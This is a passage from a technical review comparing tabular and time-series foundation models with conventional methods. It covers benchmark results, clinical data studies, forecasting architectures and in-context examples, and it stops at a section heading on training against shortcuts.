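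A model that has learned the quirks of the known districts may do well on random test rows and badly on a new district. Tuning can guard against this by holding out whole groups during validation, as with the wilderness areas in the test of Thinking mode. BeyondArena tuned its conventional models this way. An in-context model with default settings has no comparable step, and BeyondArena removed the column that identified the group, so the model couldn't identify which labelled rows came from the same group.

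Testing on the wrong kind of split can hide the problem. The musk dataset describes several shapes of each molecule, and the task is to predict whether the molecule smells of musk. When Purucker and colleagues split its rows at random, other shapes of the test molecules appeared in the training data, and almost every model made no errors. The models also ranked very differently under random and grouped splits, with a correlation of 0.60 between the two rankings, and 0.49 on a second dataset.

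However, the evidence on grouped data is limited. With only 18 datasets, just 5% of the pairwise differences between methods were statistically significant. The regression still showed a clear disadvantage for foundation models as a family, including a disadvantage of 5.6 places in the ranking on tables with at most 100,000 rows.

### Missing results on the largest tables

Two of the three foundation models have no results of their own on the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows. Purucker and colleagues ran TabPFN-2.6 only on datasets of the size its developer designed it for. TabDPT retrieves separate context rows for every query and would have needed eight million forward passes to cross-validate on a million rows. The researchers filled both models' gaps with the scores of a random forest with default settings, which came 24th of the 27 entries on the full benchmark.

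TabPFN-2.6's rating of 1,224 thus combines its own results on 120 datasets with a much weaker model's results on the other 22. Combining them is reasonable for ranking tools that have to handle every table, but the rating does not measure how accurately TabPFN-2.6 would predict from a large context. The default random forest also determines the ratings of both models on the subset of large tables.

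The weakness on large tables is still real. TabICLv2 did run on them, though it used a single pass instead of an ensemble on the five largest. The regression leaves out the filled-in scores, so its estimate of 8.0 places comes from TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3. The result didn't change when the researchers included those scores.

### TabPFN-3.5 on the same benchmark

Prior Labs tested its TabPFN-3.5 model on a reduced version of BeyondArena with all 142 datasets but fewer splits of each. The model ranked first overall and improved on TabPFN-3 in every category. Tuned and ensembled neural networks still outperformed it on the full grouped, temporal and large subsets. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models on grouped and temporal splits and outperformed them in the other categories.

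The result on grouped data depends on Prior Labs giving its models the group identifier, which BeyondArena normally removes, where rows in the same group can have different labels. A new district's identifier doesn't reveal its prices, but the model can use the known districts' identifiers to tell which sales belong together.

| Grouped datasets | Elo without identifier | Elo with identifier | Rank without | Rank with |
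|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 rows | 1,240 | 1,288 | 6 | 1 |
| All sizes | 1,187 | 1,267 | 9 | 4 |

Prior Labs argues that this makes the comparison fairer, since the tuned models already benefit from validation on held-out groups. Prior Labs also gave the identifier to the other models. TabFM gained 20 points on the smaller grouped tables, while the conventional models gained nothing with their default settings. Prior Labs did not test tuned versions with the identifier. Users usually have the identifier and can include it, so the higher figure is a fair estimate of what TabPFN-3.5 can do in practice. It is weaker evidence that TabPFN-3.5 has caught up with conventional models when both have the same information.

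Prior Labs also changed its generator to produce more grouped data, more wide tables and more columns with many categories, all of which it had listed as weaknesses on BeyondArena. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it prepared TabPFN-3.5 for problems already known from the benchmark, so success on grouped data from elsewhere would be stronger evidence than success on BeyondArena.

The two papers also share authors. Lennart Purucker, Nick Erickson, Alan Arazi and Frank Hutter all worked on BeyondArena and belong to Prior Labs, and Purucker and Erickson also help maintain TabArena. David Holzmüller, another BeyondArena author, helped create both RealMLP and TabICLv2. *Beyond IID* discloses these interests, and its main result was unfavourable to Prior Labs' model at the time. The results for TabPFN-3.5 come from Prior Labs alone.

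Prior Labs compared TabPFN-3.5 directly with TabFM on the 116 smaller datasets that both models could process. TabPFN-3.5 led overall and in every category except tables with 1,000 to 10,000 rows, where TabFM was ahead. TabFM could not handle three of the excluded datasets because they had more than ten classes, and it ran out of memory on two others.

Two benchmarks by other groups support the results on random splits. Prior Labs compared TabPFN-3.5 with other researchers' published results on TALENT, a collection of 300 tables. On 274 of these tables, its average rank was 2.95, compared with 5.35 for TabICLv2. In a larger version with 337 tables, it beat the best conventional model on 91%. ScoringBench uses 101 regression datasets to test predicted distributions instead of single values, and TabPFN-3.5 had the best average rank of 53 methods. Prior Labs ran its own model on both benchmarks,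 but it also reran TabPFN-3 on ScoringBench and closely reproduced the published scores.

### Hospital data

Researchers who developed none of the foundation models have compared them with boosted trees, often under tighter limits on the context. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) tested eight foundation models on 171 classification datasets. They mainly studied how many of a network's layers are necessary, but they also tuned XGBoost and LightGBM on each dataset with 30 random configurations. TabFM beat both tuned tree models, even after the researchers replaced half of its 24 transformer blocks with a single linear map. This result supports the TabArena ranking.

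Eight of the datasets are clinical, ranging from 270 rows on heart disease to 26,538 from MIMIC-III and 30,000 from eICU, two databases of intensive-care patients. The researchers split both databases so that no patient appeared in both training and test data. They also limited TabPFN-3 to 3,000 labelled rows, about a sixth of the 18,000 available for training in MIMIC-III. If boosted trees win on either database, they might therefore still not beat TabPFN-3 when it is given all the rows. The limit made no difference on the five smallest clinical datasets. The researchers used one pass instead of an ensemble, which lowered TabPFN-3's AUC by only about 0.002 on average across the eight datasets.

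In *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, Campos, Rocha and colleagues studied how well models perform as medical records change over the years. They used a Brazilian registry with 9.6 million records from 67,267 kidney patients between 1997 and 2015, and predicted whether each patient would die within the calendar year. For every test year from 2007 to 2015, they refitted the conventional models on the previous ten years and gave the foundation models examples from the same period.

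They also tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a version pretrained to account for change over time, which receives the period each row comes from. The table gives F1 scores for deaths, which are high only if a model finds most of the deaths and raises few false alarms. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed death rates.

| Model | Average F1, 2007–2015 | F1 in 2015 | Average calibration error |
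|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.316 | 0.212 | 0.240 |
| LightGBM | 0.247 | 0.178 | 0.177 |
| XGBoost | 0.238 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| TabICL | 0.222 | 0.109 | 0.263 |
| TabPFN | 0.221 | 0.103 | 0.215 |
| Random forest | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.089 |

The ordinary foundation models did slightly worse than boosted trees on average and much worse in 2015, when incomplete records cut the recorded death rate from about 10% to 4.2%. Campos and colleagues describe XGBoost as the leader that year, but Drift-Resilient TabPFN and LightGBM were both ahead of it by these F1 scores. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which was pretrained to handle change, had the best F1 overall. This suggests that the ordinary models did worse because of what they learned in pretraining, not because they learn from examples in context.

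The comparison was uneven because the foundation models used at most about 3,000 examples of each outcome, while the conventional models used all the balanced training data. The researchers also used LightGBM to choose the 500 input columns, which may have favoured tree models.

All the probabilities were unreliable, probably in part because of how the researchers prepared the data. They balanced the training examples so that half were deaths, but only 4% to 26% of patients died in the test years. A model given a balanced context may estimate a typical patient's risk of death at 50%, even if the real rate is 10%. This matters especially for in-context learning, because the network bases its predictions partly on the proportions in the context.

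TabICL was the best at ranking patients by risk over two years, with a corrected concordance index of 0.542. Every other model scored below 0.5, the score expected from a random ordering.

### Very small tables

In-context learning has a practical advantage when labelled rows are scarce, because it needs no validation data to choose settings. Suppose a hospital has 60 labelled patients and must choose between two models that are each right about 80% of the time. Even if cross-validation tests both models on all 60 patients, the standard error of each measured accuracy is about 5 percentage points, so the hospital could easily choose the worse model. With an in-context model, the hospital can use all 60 patients as examples without having to make this choice.

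BeyondArena offers some support for this argument. Purucker and colleagues tuned four conventional models in two ways on datasets with fewer than 500 training rows. All four had better test results with five-fold cross-validation repeated five times than with a single eight-fold run, and RealMLP gained the most. When data are scarce, the result of tuning depends a lot on how carefully someone does it.

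TabICLv2 had the best average rank on the 52 datasets with 100 to 1,000 training rows. But in the regression, with other properties held fixed, the best foundation model ranked only 0.3 places higher on these tables than on tables with 10,000 to 100,000 rows, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that foundation models' advantage grows as tables shrink.

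BeyondArena excludes datasets with fewer than 100 training rows. Purucker and colleagues say these need a different testing procedure because they may have too few rows to split for cross-validation. Cannistraci and Vogt tested small networks of the TabPFN type at about this limit, using 100 labelled rows and five columns from each of four clinical datasets. A network with two transformer blocks reached an average AUC of 0.902, and one with three blocks reached 0.894. So even a very small pretrained network can make useful predictions from 100 examples. But the experiment did not include a conventional model for comparison, and a simple formula fitted to the same five columns might have done as well.

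## Forecasting a new series from its own history

A forecaster often has only the past values of the series it has to continue, without the labelled rows that a table gives a network to compare with the query. On the two main public benchmarks, the best pretrained forecasters now predict more accurately from those past values than models fitted to each dataset. They do much better still when the input also includes related series or known future events.

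### From daily sales to patches

Suppose a bakery has recorded its sales for 736 days, a little over two years, and wants a forecast for the next 32. Chronos-2 first rescales the series, much as tabular models rescale columns. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the history, each value y becomes

$$z=\sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

The inverse hyperbolic sine barely changes small numbers and compresses large ones like a logarithm. If the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is 50, a day with 250 sales is one standard deviation above the mean and becomes 0.88. A festival day with 1,200 sales is 20 standard deviations above the mean but becomes only 3.69, so it can't dominate the other values.

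The software then cuts the series into 46 patches of 16 days. Each day has a value, a position and a marker for whether the value is missing, so a patch contains 48 numbers, which a small network turns into one vector. Comparing all 46 patches takes 2,116 comparisons, while comparing 736 single days would take 541,696. Larger patches need fewer comparisons but lose detail. When Ansari and colleagues trained versions with patches of 64 steps, the skill score on fev-bench fell from 35.2% to 30.8%. Patches of 8 steps improved results on a benchmark of short series but worsened them on GIFT-Eval.

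The positions are counts, not calendar dates, so the network has to find the weekly pattern in the series' values. Each patch of 16 days starts two weekdays later than the last, so Saturdays fall in a different place each time. Two empty patches at the end represent the next 32 days, and after the last layer their vectors contain the forecast.

### Quantiles for each future day

For each future day, Chronos-2 outputs 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. Sales should stay below the 90% quantile nine times in ten. If the network outputs 0.5 for that quantile, undoing the scaling gives 200 + 50 · sinh(0.5), or about 226 sales.

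The network learns to predict quantiles by minimizing the pinball loss. For the quantile at level q, the loss is q for each unit the true value is above the forecast and 1 − q for each unit it is below. At q = 0.9, raising the forecast by one unit therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 if sales turn out higher and increases it by 0.1 if they turn out lower. These effects cancel on average when 0.9p = 0.1(1 − p), where p is the probability of higher sales. This gives p = 0.1, so the best forecast is the value that sales have a 10% chance of exceeding, which is the 90% quantile.

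*Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan et al., 2026), a report on Mistral's family of forecasters, connects this kind of forecasting to prior-fitted networks. For each quantile level, the ideal output is that quantile of the posterior predictive distribution, with the pretraining series as the prior. Too many erratic series in pretraining would widen the forecasts even for a bakery with very regular sales, and too few would make the network overconfident.

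Each quantile applies to one day, so the bakery can't add up seven of them to plan a week. Suppose daily sales are independent and normally distributed, with mean 200 and standard deviation 30. The 90% quantile for a day is 238, and seven of these add up to 1,669. But the 90% quantile for the weekly total is 1,502, because high and low days partly cancel. Calculating the weekly quantile requires the joint distribution of sales across the seven days, which Chronos-2 doesn't provide.

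### How TimesFM, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 differ

The three designs differ mainly in how information moves along the series.

| | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 330 million | 120 million | 38 million for one series, 83 million for several |
| Patch length | 32 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
| Use of the past | attention to earlier patches only | attention in both directions | a memory of fixed size, updated patch by patch |

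Google's TimesFM models are causal, meaning that they process each patch using only that patch and earlier ones. A causal model can train on forecasts from every position in a series in one pass, whereas Chronos-2 trains on one split into past and future at a time. Earlier versions of TimesFM forecast one patch, added it to the input and then forecast the next, so errors could build up. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a version that fills in placeholders for the whole forecast period at once.

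Training hides runs of patches to prepare the network for these placeholders. Later forecasts in the same series then can't use the hidden patches as history. Timestral avoids this by giving each patch two tokens in training, one with the observed values and an empty one for the forecast. This roughly doubles the number of tokens.

In Chronos-2, later patches affect the representations of earlier ones, so each new observation requires a fresh pass over the whole history. A causal transformer can store its intermediate results, but the memory this takes grows with the series. TiRex-2 uses an xLSTM, a recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory with each new patch.

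Reprocessing a series' history at every update hardly matters for a bakery with daily data, but it can determine whether a model is usable for a sensor that reports every second. In *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge*, Pichler, Podest and colleagues (2026) measured the time and energy that models needed on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. TiRex-2 needed about 120 milliseconds and half a joule per update, even after a million steps. The small version of Chronos-2 needed 3,405 joules to reprocess 524,160 steps.

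### Related series and known events

Chronos-2 alternates attention along time with group attention, which combines information from different series at the same patch. The user groups series by giving them the same group number. A chain with 30 bakeries can forecast each shop alone or put them all in one group.

A group can also contain covariates, which are other variables that may help predict sales. If the chain has already planned its promotions, the software also fills in the promotion column for future days. It leaves those days empty for covariates whose future values are unknown, such as the number of visitors.

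Suppose the bakery sold about 200 loaves on ordinary days and 240 on promotion days. The network can infer a 20% increase from the history and apply it to the planned promotion dates. Jain and Sen show a similar forecast for ice cream, in which TimesFM-3 predicts about 20% more sales on each promotion day. Without the promotion column, its forecast continues the weekly pattern.

Causal models need to prevent later sales from leaking into a forecast through the covariates. The network can use the whole promotion calendar, including future entries, because the bakery knows it in advance. But if the calendar's tokens could also use information from sales, they could carry later sales back to the patch the network is learning to forecast. TiRex-2 therefore lets sales tokens use information from covariates but not the reverse. In tests by Podest and colleagues, removing this restriction lowered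 the skill score for probabilistic forecasts on fev-bench by 4.4 points from 45.5. Removing group attention lowered it by 9.7 points, and by 18.7 on the tasks with covariates known in advance.

Related series can improve a forecast even without covariates. When Ansari and colleagues forecast 110 components of Germany's consumer price index, Chronos-2 did about as well as classical methods when it forecast each component alone, and better than them when it forecast related products together. Grouping series that behave very differently can make forecasts worse, so Ansari and colleagues advise testing both grouped and separate forecasts on past data. The series in a group all stop at the same date, unlike the worked examples that Sen and Zhou place in the context.

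### What the history cannot show

Suppose two bakeries have identical sales for 736 days, and one of them will close for repairs next week. A forecaster that receives only the sales must give both the same forecast, however large or well trained it is. It can infer the usual level, the weekly pattern and the trend from past sales, but not the closure.

History alone is a weak form of in-context learning. In a table, each labelled row pairs an input with an outcome, so the network can learn how the input affects the outcome. A promotion column does the same for a series by pairing each past day's result with whether there was a promotion. Without that column, the history shows that some days were unusually good but gives the network nothing to link them to. Chen and Wang make the related point that conditioning on the observed history does not specify how the underlying process changes.

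Ansari and colleagues show how extra information can change a forecast, using the example of a shop that closed for a long period. Given only sales, Chronos-2 produced very wide forecast intervals because nothing in its input explained the zeros. When the input included a column showing whether the shop was open, the intervals stayed narrow during the closure and the forecast rose again at the reopening. In another test, they supplied a plan with promotions every day, a pattern that never occurred in the history. The forecast was high, but its intervals widened considerably.

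Adding weather data can greatly improve a forecast of river flow. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on 1,582 German river catchments using the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a constant forecast at the observed mean. Its median score was 0.15 when it received only past river flow and 0.68 when it also received rainfall, radiation and temperature. An ensemble of neural networks trained on these catchments reached 0.90. Because the inputs included the actual weather of the test year, which nobody has in advance, the test shows that Chronos-2 can infer how rain affects a river but does not show that it can predict the flow a year ahead.

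### Scores on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

GIFT-Eval covers 55 datasets in 97 settings, each a combination of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast length. It emphasises frequent measurements and long forecasts. The 100 tasks in fev-bench cover areas such as energy, retail, health and cloud computing, and most involve several series or covariates.

Skill scores on both compare a model's error with that of the seasonal naive forecast. They use a geometric mean, so a model that halves the error on one task and doubles it on another scores 0. The table shows skill scores for MASE in per cent, with 95% intervals where available. The first four rows use results that Petralia and colleagues compiled in October 2026, and the others come from Ansari and colleagues.

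| Model | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 34.3 | 39.5 |
| t0-gamma | 33.9 | 38.0 |
| TimesFM-3 | 33.3 | 37.8 |
| TiRex-2 | 30.3 | 33.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 30.2 (26.5 to 34.5) | 35.5 (31.6 to 39.5) |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 29.5 (25.5 to 34.2) | 30.3 (26.7 to 34.2) |
| CatBoost, fitted | – | 23.7 (18.9 to 28.2) |
| TFT, fitted | 8.5 (−0.4 to 16.1) | 20.5 (15.7 to 25.5) |
| PatchTST, fitted | 15.1 (9.4 to 20.9) | 18.4 (13.4 to 23.6) |
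| Statistical ensemble | −52.6 (−111.6 to −12.2) | 15.7 (11.4 to 19.8) |
| AutoARIMA | −7.4 (−42.3 to 4.8) | 11.2 (6.9 to 15.4) |

The first six are pretrained, including t0-gamma, which comes from a start-up, The Forecasting Company. TFT and PatchTST are neural networks that users train on each dataset. AutoARIMA automatically chooses a classical model that predicts each value from earlier values and errors. The statistical ensemble combines AutoARIMA with two other classical methods.

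On fev-bench, the gap between pretrained and fitted models is clear. The interval for CatBoost, the best fitted model, ends at 28.2, and the interval for Chronos-2 starts at 31.6. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) repeats a criticism that such comparisons often use poorly tuned classical models instead of the combinations that win forecasting competitions. That criticism applies only partly here, because Ansari and colleagues included an ensemble, tuned the preprocessing for the tree models on each task, and let the neural networks train for up to 24 hours. But the ensemble failed on 11 tasks and received the seasonal naive score for those. Several of Chronos-2's developers also built fev-bench.

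The order at the top is much less certain. Timestral-209M leads t0-gamma by 0.3 points on GIFT-Eval and 1.5 on fev-bench. Petralia and colleagues give no intervals for these scores, but they report that Timestral won most tasks against each of the main competitors. Overlapping intervals don't settle which model is better, because all models face the same tasks and can be compared task by task. In such a test, Chronos-2 was significantly better than TimesFM-2.5 on fev-bench but not on GIFT-Eval. Podest and colleagues found that in probabilistic forecasting, TiRex-2 beat Chronos-2 on 51% of fev-bench tasks, with an interval from 41% to 60%.

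The statistical ensemble's score of −52.6 on GIFT-Eval is probably due to a few extremely bad forecasts, since the ensemble won 36% of its comparisons with other models, more than the 29% for the seasonal naive forecast. Classical methods do better on short histories. On Chronos-Bench-II, whose series average fewer than 300 steps, the ensemble scored 19.6 (12.4 to 27.4) and Chronos-2 scored 26.5 (19.9 to 33.7). Ansari and colleagues recommend trying statistical models on short monthly, quarterly or yearly series, and report that Chronos-2's forecasts get worse with fewer than about ten observations.

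### A tabular model as a forecaster

TabPFN can forecast if the software turns the series into a table. Each past day becomes a row, with columns such as the day number, weekday and month, and that day's sales as the label. The 32 future days are the query rows, and a promotion schedule can be added as another column. TabPFN ignores the order of rows, so all its information about time comes from these columns.

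An early version of this method, TabPFN-TS, scored 27.6 (23.0 to 32.0) on fev-bench in tests by Ansari and colleagues, ahead of CatBoost. TabPFN-TS's median running time was 89 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2. On GIFT-Eval it scored only 16.6. In May 2026, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-TS-3, a version of TabPFN-3 specialised for time series, ranked second on fev-bench. TimesFM-3 and Timestral came out after that report.

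According to Prior Labs, the general TabPFN-3.5 model soon beat the specialised TabPFN-TS-3 on fev-bench, without any fine-tuning on time series. A network trained to predict labels in tables can therefore forecast well when dates are converted into columns. The network isn't completely new to time series, though, because the data generator for TabPFN-3 already included variables that influence one another over time.

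### A failure on cloud data

These models can score well on average and still do badly in a particular domain. In 2025, Toner and colleagues reported that, on cloud infrastructure data, a seasonal naive forecast beat every foundation model they tested. This forecast copies the last cycle, which works well if demand jumps at the same times every day. One possible explanation is that pretrained networks smooth out such jumps if similar series were rare in their pretraining data.

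Later models did better in broader tests. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divided series into eight structural types. On the short-horizon part of GIFT-Eval, TimesFM-3's error was between 51% and 70% of the seasonal naive error, depending on the type, and every foundation model in the study beat the seasonal naive forecast on all eight. Chronos-2's pretraining data include 100,000 series each from Alibaba, Microsoft Azure and Google cloud records. None of this repeats the comparison by Toner and colleagues, so a cloud operator should still test a new forecaster against the seasonal naive forecast on its own data.

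### Histories longer than those in training

Pichler and colleagues gave nine forecasters longer and longer stretches of recent history from ten fev-bench tasks with series of at least 50,000 steps. On average, no model forecast better when given a history longer than any it was trained on, and eight of the nine forecast worse.

| Forecaster | Longest history in training | Accuracy on longer histories |
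|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 2,048 steps | collapses, and is the first to fall below seasonal naive |
| Chronos-Bolt | 2,048 steps | falls below seasonal naive |
| Chronos-2 | 8,192 steps | falls below seasonal naive |
| Toto-1.0 and Toto-2.0 | 4,096 steps | declines gradually |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 16,256 steps | declines gradually |
| TiRex-2 | 8,192 steps | stays level |

As with tables that have too many rows, the likely cause is that the network was never trained on such inputs. Chronos-2, for example, represents the position of each step as a fraction of 8,192, so a longer history produces positions outside the range used in training.

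Recurrence alone doesn't prevent the problem, since both TiRex and TiRex-2 are recurrent. Pichler and colleagues suggest that a new kind of memory block in TiRex-2 may explain the difference, but the two models also differ in size, training data and training length. The same group developed both TiRex models and ran the comparison. Podest and colleagues had earlier run TiRex-2 on a simulated series of 32 million steps and found no loss of accuracy. Each value in that series depended mainly on the previous value and a covariate, so the test doesn't show whether TiRex-2 uses distant events.

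Users can avoid the collapse by passing only the most recent part of the series. Pichler and colleagues had to remove length limits from some of the released software to produce the collapse. However, when measurements are frequent, the shortened history may miss longer patterns. A history of 8,192 steps covers more than 22 years of daily sales, but only 5.7 days of data recorded every minute, which is less than one full week. For hourly data, it covers just under a year, so Ansari and colleagues suggest averaging to a coarser frequency or fine-tuning on longer histories if there is a yearly pattern.

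Developers have responded by training on longer series. Lengthening Chronos-2's training series from 2,048 to 8,192 time steps raised its GIFT-Eval score from 28.1 to 30.2, mostly because of gains on tasks with data recorded every minute or every five minutes. Its fev-bench score rose only from 35.2 to 35.5. Timestral's final training stage uses series of 32,768 time steps, or almost 23 days of minute-by-minute data.

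## Giving a forecaster examples from the new dataset

A bakery chain has only a few weeks of sales data from a newly opened shop but several years from its other shops. Chronos-2 can use the other shops' series only if they cover the same dates as the new shop's. A forecaster can also take worked examples as input, such as older stretches of data from other shops that show how sales developed. In published tests, such examples reduced forecast errors by a few per cent on most datasets and by much more on a few. They matter most when the task isn't forecasting, because they then determine what kind of output the network should produce.

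### Fifty series in one context

*In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Faw, Sen and colleagues, 2025) presented TimesFM-ICF, a version of Google's TimesFM that accepts up to 50 examples. The "fine-tuning" in the title refers to extra pretraining that the developer does once, not to training on the user's data.

The researchers started from a TimesFM model pretrained on about 400 billion time points and continued its pretraining on groups of 50 windows from related series. Each window has up to 640 steps, or 20 patches of 32 steps. The windows in a group come either from one long series or from different series in the same dataset. The researchers left out Wikipedia page views at this stage because the series for different articles need not be related.

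If the software joined the windows end to end, the network could mistake them for a single series. Suppose weekly sales were 100, 110, 120 and 130 in one shop, and 130, 120, 110 and 100 in another. The new shop has sold 100, 110, 120 and 130 so far. Joined together, the twelve numbers rise, fall and rise again, and if that pattern continued, the next value would be about 120. Treated separately, each series is a steady trend, and the natural forecast for the new shop is 140. TimesFM-ICF therefore places a separator token, a learned vector of 1,280 numbers, after each example.

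The four values from the new shop fit both a trend and the start of a wave, so they aren't enough to tell which forecast is right. If the other shops' sales repeatedly rose for four weeks and then fell for four, 120 would be the better forecast. Faw and colleagues show similar cases in which examples resolve the ambiguity.

When the network processes a patch, it can use everything earlier in the context, including the separators and the patches of earlier examples. During the extra pretraining, it forecasts every window in the group. The number of preceding examples rises from 0 for the first window to 49 for the last, so the network learns to forecast with any number of examples in that range.

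The original TimesFM also added a code for each patch's position in the series. With several examples in a row, the first patch of the second example would be at position 22, which never occurred in the original pretraining. Faw and colleagues therefore pretrained the base model without position codes, and it was as accurate as the original. The network can still infer the order of the patches because it processes each one without access to later ones.

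When Faw and colleagues gave the same examples to Moirai, a forecaster that accepts several series at once, its forecasts got worse. Moirai assumes that all its input series cover the same dates, but the examples came from different periods.

### Accuracy on 23 new datasets

Faw and colleagues tested the model on 23 datasets that were not used in any of its pretraining. If a series was long enough, they took five examples from its own recent past and the rest at random from other series in the dataset. They divided each MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast and took the geometric mean over the datasets.

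| Method | Relative MASE |
|---|---|
| TimesFM, fine-tuned on each dataset | 0.776 |
| TimesFM-ICF, with examples | 0.777 |
| TimesFM with a longer history | 0.811 |
| PatchTST, fitted | 0.818 |
| N-HiTS, fitted | 0.824 |
| Chronos, largest first version | 0.827 |
| TimesFM, base model | 0.834 |
| Ensemble of statistical methods | 0.837 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 |

TimesFM-ICF's error was 6.8% lower than the base model's and 5% lower than that of PatchTST, the best model fitted from scratch. It matched the better of two fine-tuned versions of TimesFM. Examples made each forecast slower, but TimesFM-ICF finished the whole benchmark in 25 minutes, while fine-tuning TimesFM for each dataset and then forecasting took 418 minutes.

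The average hides large differences between datasets. The next table shows ordinary MASE for six of them.

| Dataset | Number of series | Base model | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity | 5 | 1.529 | 0.805 | 0.753 |
| Exchange rates | 8 | 2.113 | 1.632 | 1.871 |
| Tourism, yearly | 518 | 3.496 | 3.224 | 3.565 |
| Dominick (retail) | 100,014 | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.835 |
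| M5 (retail) | 30,490 | 0.916 | 0.924 | 0.904 |
| M1, yearly | 181 | 3.591 | 4.299 | 3.284 |

TimesFM-ICF beat the base model on 18 of the 23 datasets. The average gain was 6.8%, but it would be about 4% without the Australian electricity dataset. On the yearly M1 data, whose series have only 24 values on average, TimesFM-ICF's error was 20% higher than the base model's.

Fine-tuning won on 12 datasets and giving examples won on 11. Fine-tuning did better on Dominick and M5, which have the most series, and on Australian electricity, which has the longest series. This is plausible because 50 examples cover only a small part of such datasets, while fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps with 16 training examples per step and could use far more of the data.

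A second test used four datasets of electricity transformer temperatures, with forecasts of 96 to 720 steps. TimesFM-ICF had a lower average error than the base model on all four. It beat the fine-tuned model on two and did slightly worse on the other two.

### How much each example adds

Faw and colleagues varied the number of examples on 17 datasets with short series, where nearly all the examples have to come from other series. The average error fell steadily as they added examples, while computing time rose. They show this result in a graph, but give rounded figures for Australian electricity, where the MASE was 1.0 without examples, 0.9 with 20 random ones and 0.8 with 50. It fell by about 0.05 per ten examples over the first 20 and about 0.03 per ten over the next 30, but the second rate mixes two kinds of example, because five of the 50 came from the past of the series being forecast.

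Without any examples, TimesFM-ICF already scored about 1.0 on Australian electricity, compared with 1.529 for the base model. Roughly 70% of the gain on this dataset therefore came from the extra pretraining, and a user would have got it without supplying examples. The 6.8% average gain also combines the effects of the extra pretraining and the examples.

A longer history is another way to give a forecaster more data. Faw and colleagues trained a version of TimesFM that reads 2,048 steps instead of 512, but its error was only 2.4% lower than the base model's. When the series are short, much of this version's context stays empty, whereas TimesFM-ICF can fill that space with other short series. Faw and colleagues limited TimesFM-ICF to five examples to make the comparison fair, but they report the same score of 0.777 as with 50. If that figure is right, the last 45 examples added nothing on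 average, which is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement on the short series.

The method of choosing the examples made little difference. The researchers tried drawing random examples only from the fifth of the series most similar in shape to the one being forecast, and this did slightly worse than drawing from the whole dataset. Sen and Zhou still list automatic selection of relevant examples as a goal for further work. They suggest forecasting demand for a new product as a practical use.

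### Examples of tasks other than forecasting

In TimesFM-ICF, the task is always to continue a series, but in principle examples could demonstrate a different task. If each example paired a series that has gaps with the complete version, the network could learn from the examples to fill the gaps in the query.

Ordinary pretraining on time series does little to teach a network to infer a task from examples in its input, because forecasting is the only task it trains on, unlike the many tasks found in a language model's training text. Xu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2025), in *In-context Pre-trained Time-Series Foundation Models adapt to Unseen Tasks*, therefore turned existing series into examples of three tasks: forecasting, filling in hidden values, and "backtracing", or reconstructing the values that came before a series begins. Each training input contained four solved examples of one task,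 followed by a query.

They applied this method, called ICTP, to the pretrained models TimesFM, MOMENT and LPTM. For each test, they left the tested task, such as backtracing, out of the additional training. They also didn't test a model on tasks from its original pretraining, such as forecasting for TimesFM.

The researchers compared ICTP with the original models, using simple tricks to apply those models to the new tasks. For backtracing, they reversed the series in time and had the model forecast as usual. For a gap, they gave the model the values on one side and had it forecast across the gap. ICTP reduced the errors by 11.3% on average for outputs of 96 steps and by 11.6% for 192 steps. The mean squared error rose in 9 of the 72 comparisons, including TimesFM's error in filling gaps in Los Angeles traffic data, which rose from 1.198 to 1.412.

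Although these tasks were new to the models, they came from datasets the models had trained on. Xu and colleagues used the same six datasets for training and testing, with the first 60% of each series for training and the last 20% for testing. The original models had no such training on these datasets, with at least one exception, since TimesFM's pretraining included the weather data. Part of the 11% may therefore come from familiarity with the data. Xu and colleagues also did not test the trained models without the four examples, which would have shown how much the examples contributed.

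### How iAmTime reads its demonstrations

In *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks*, Saha and Shmakov (2026) extended the idea with iAmTime, a 300-million-parameter model developed at Walmart. Each demonstration pairs an input series with an output series, and the relation between them defines the task. The model receives no task name and has no separate output layer for each task.

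| Task | Input in each demonstration | Output in each demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | past values | the values that followed |
| Filling gaps | a series with hidden values | the complete series |
| Finding anomalies | a series with unusual stretches | 1 at unusual steps, 0 elsewhere |
| Classification | a series | a constant that stands for its class |
| Separating signals (training only) | the sum of several signals | one of those signals |

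iAmTime processes the series within each demonstration much as Chronos-2 processes a group. It also gives each demonstration and the query a set of special tokens that summarise their parts. One token summarises the past values of the target, others the covariates, and another the demonstrated output. A start token can draw on all parts, and a middle token draws on the input side. Masks prevent each token from using other parts.

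The tokens within each demonstration then exchange information, so its start and middle tokens can represent how its input relates to its output. Next, the query's start and middle tokens receive information from the corresponding tokens of all the demonstrations. Everything the query gets from a demonstration therefore passes through two tokens, whereas in TimesFM-ICF the query's patches can draw on every patch of every example.

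In the last step, the network computes two vectors, γ and β, from each of the query's two tokens and uses them to change the query's patches:

$$h\leftarrow h\odot(1+\gamma)+\beta.$$

Here h is the vector for a patch, and ⊙ means multiplication component by component. If γ and β are both zero, h stays the same. If a component of γ is −1, the matching component of β replaces that component of h. The vectors from the start token apply to all patches of the query, and those from the middle token apply only to the patches that will contain the answer. The network repeats these steps in each of its 12 layers.

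### Training against shortcuts

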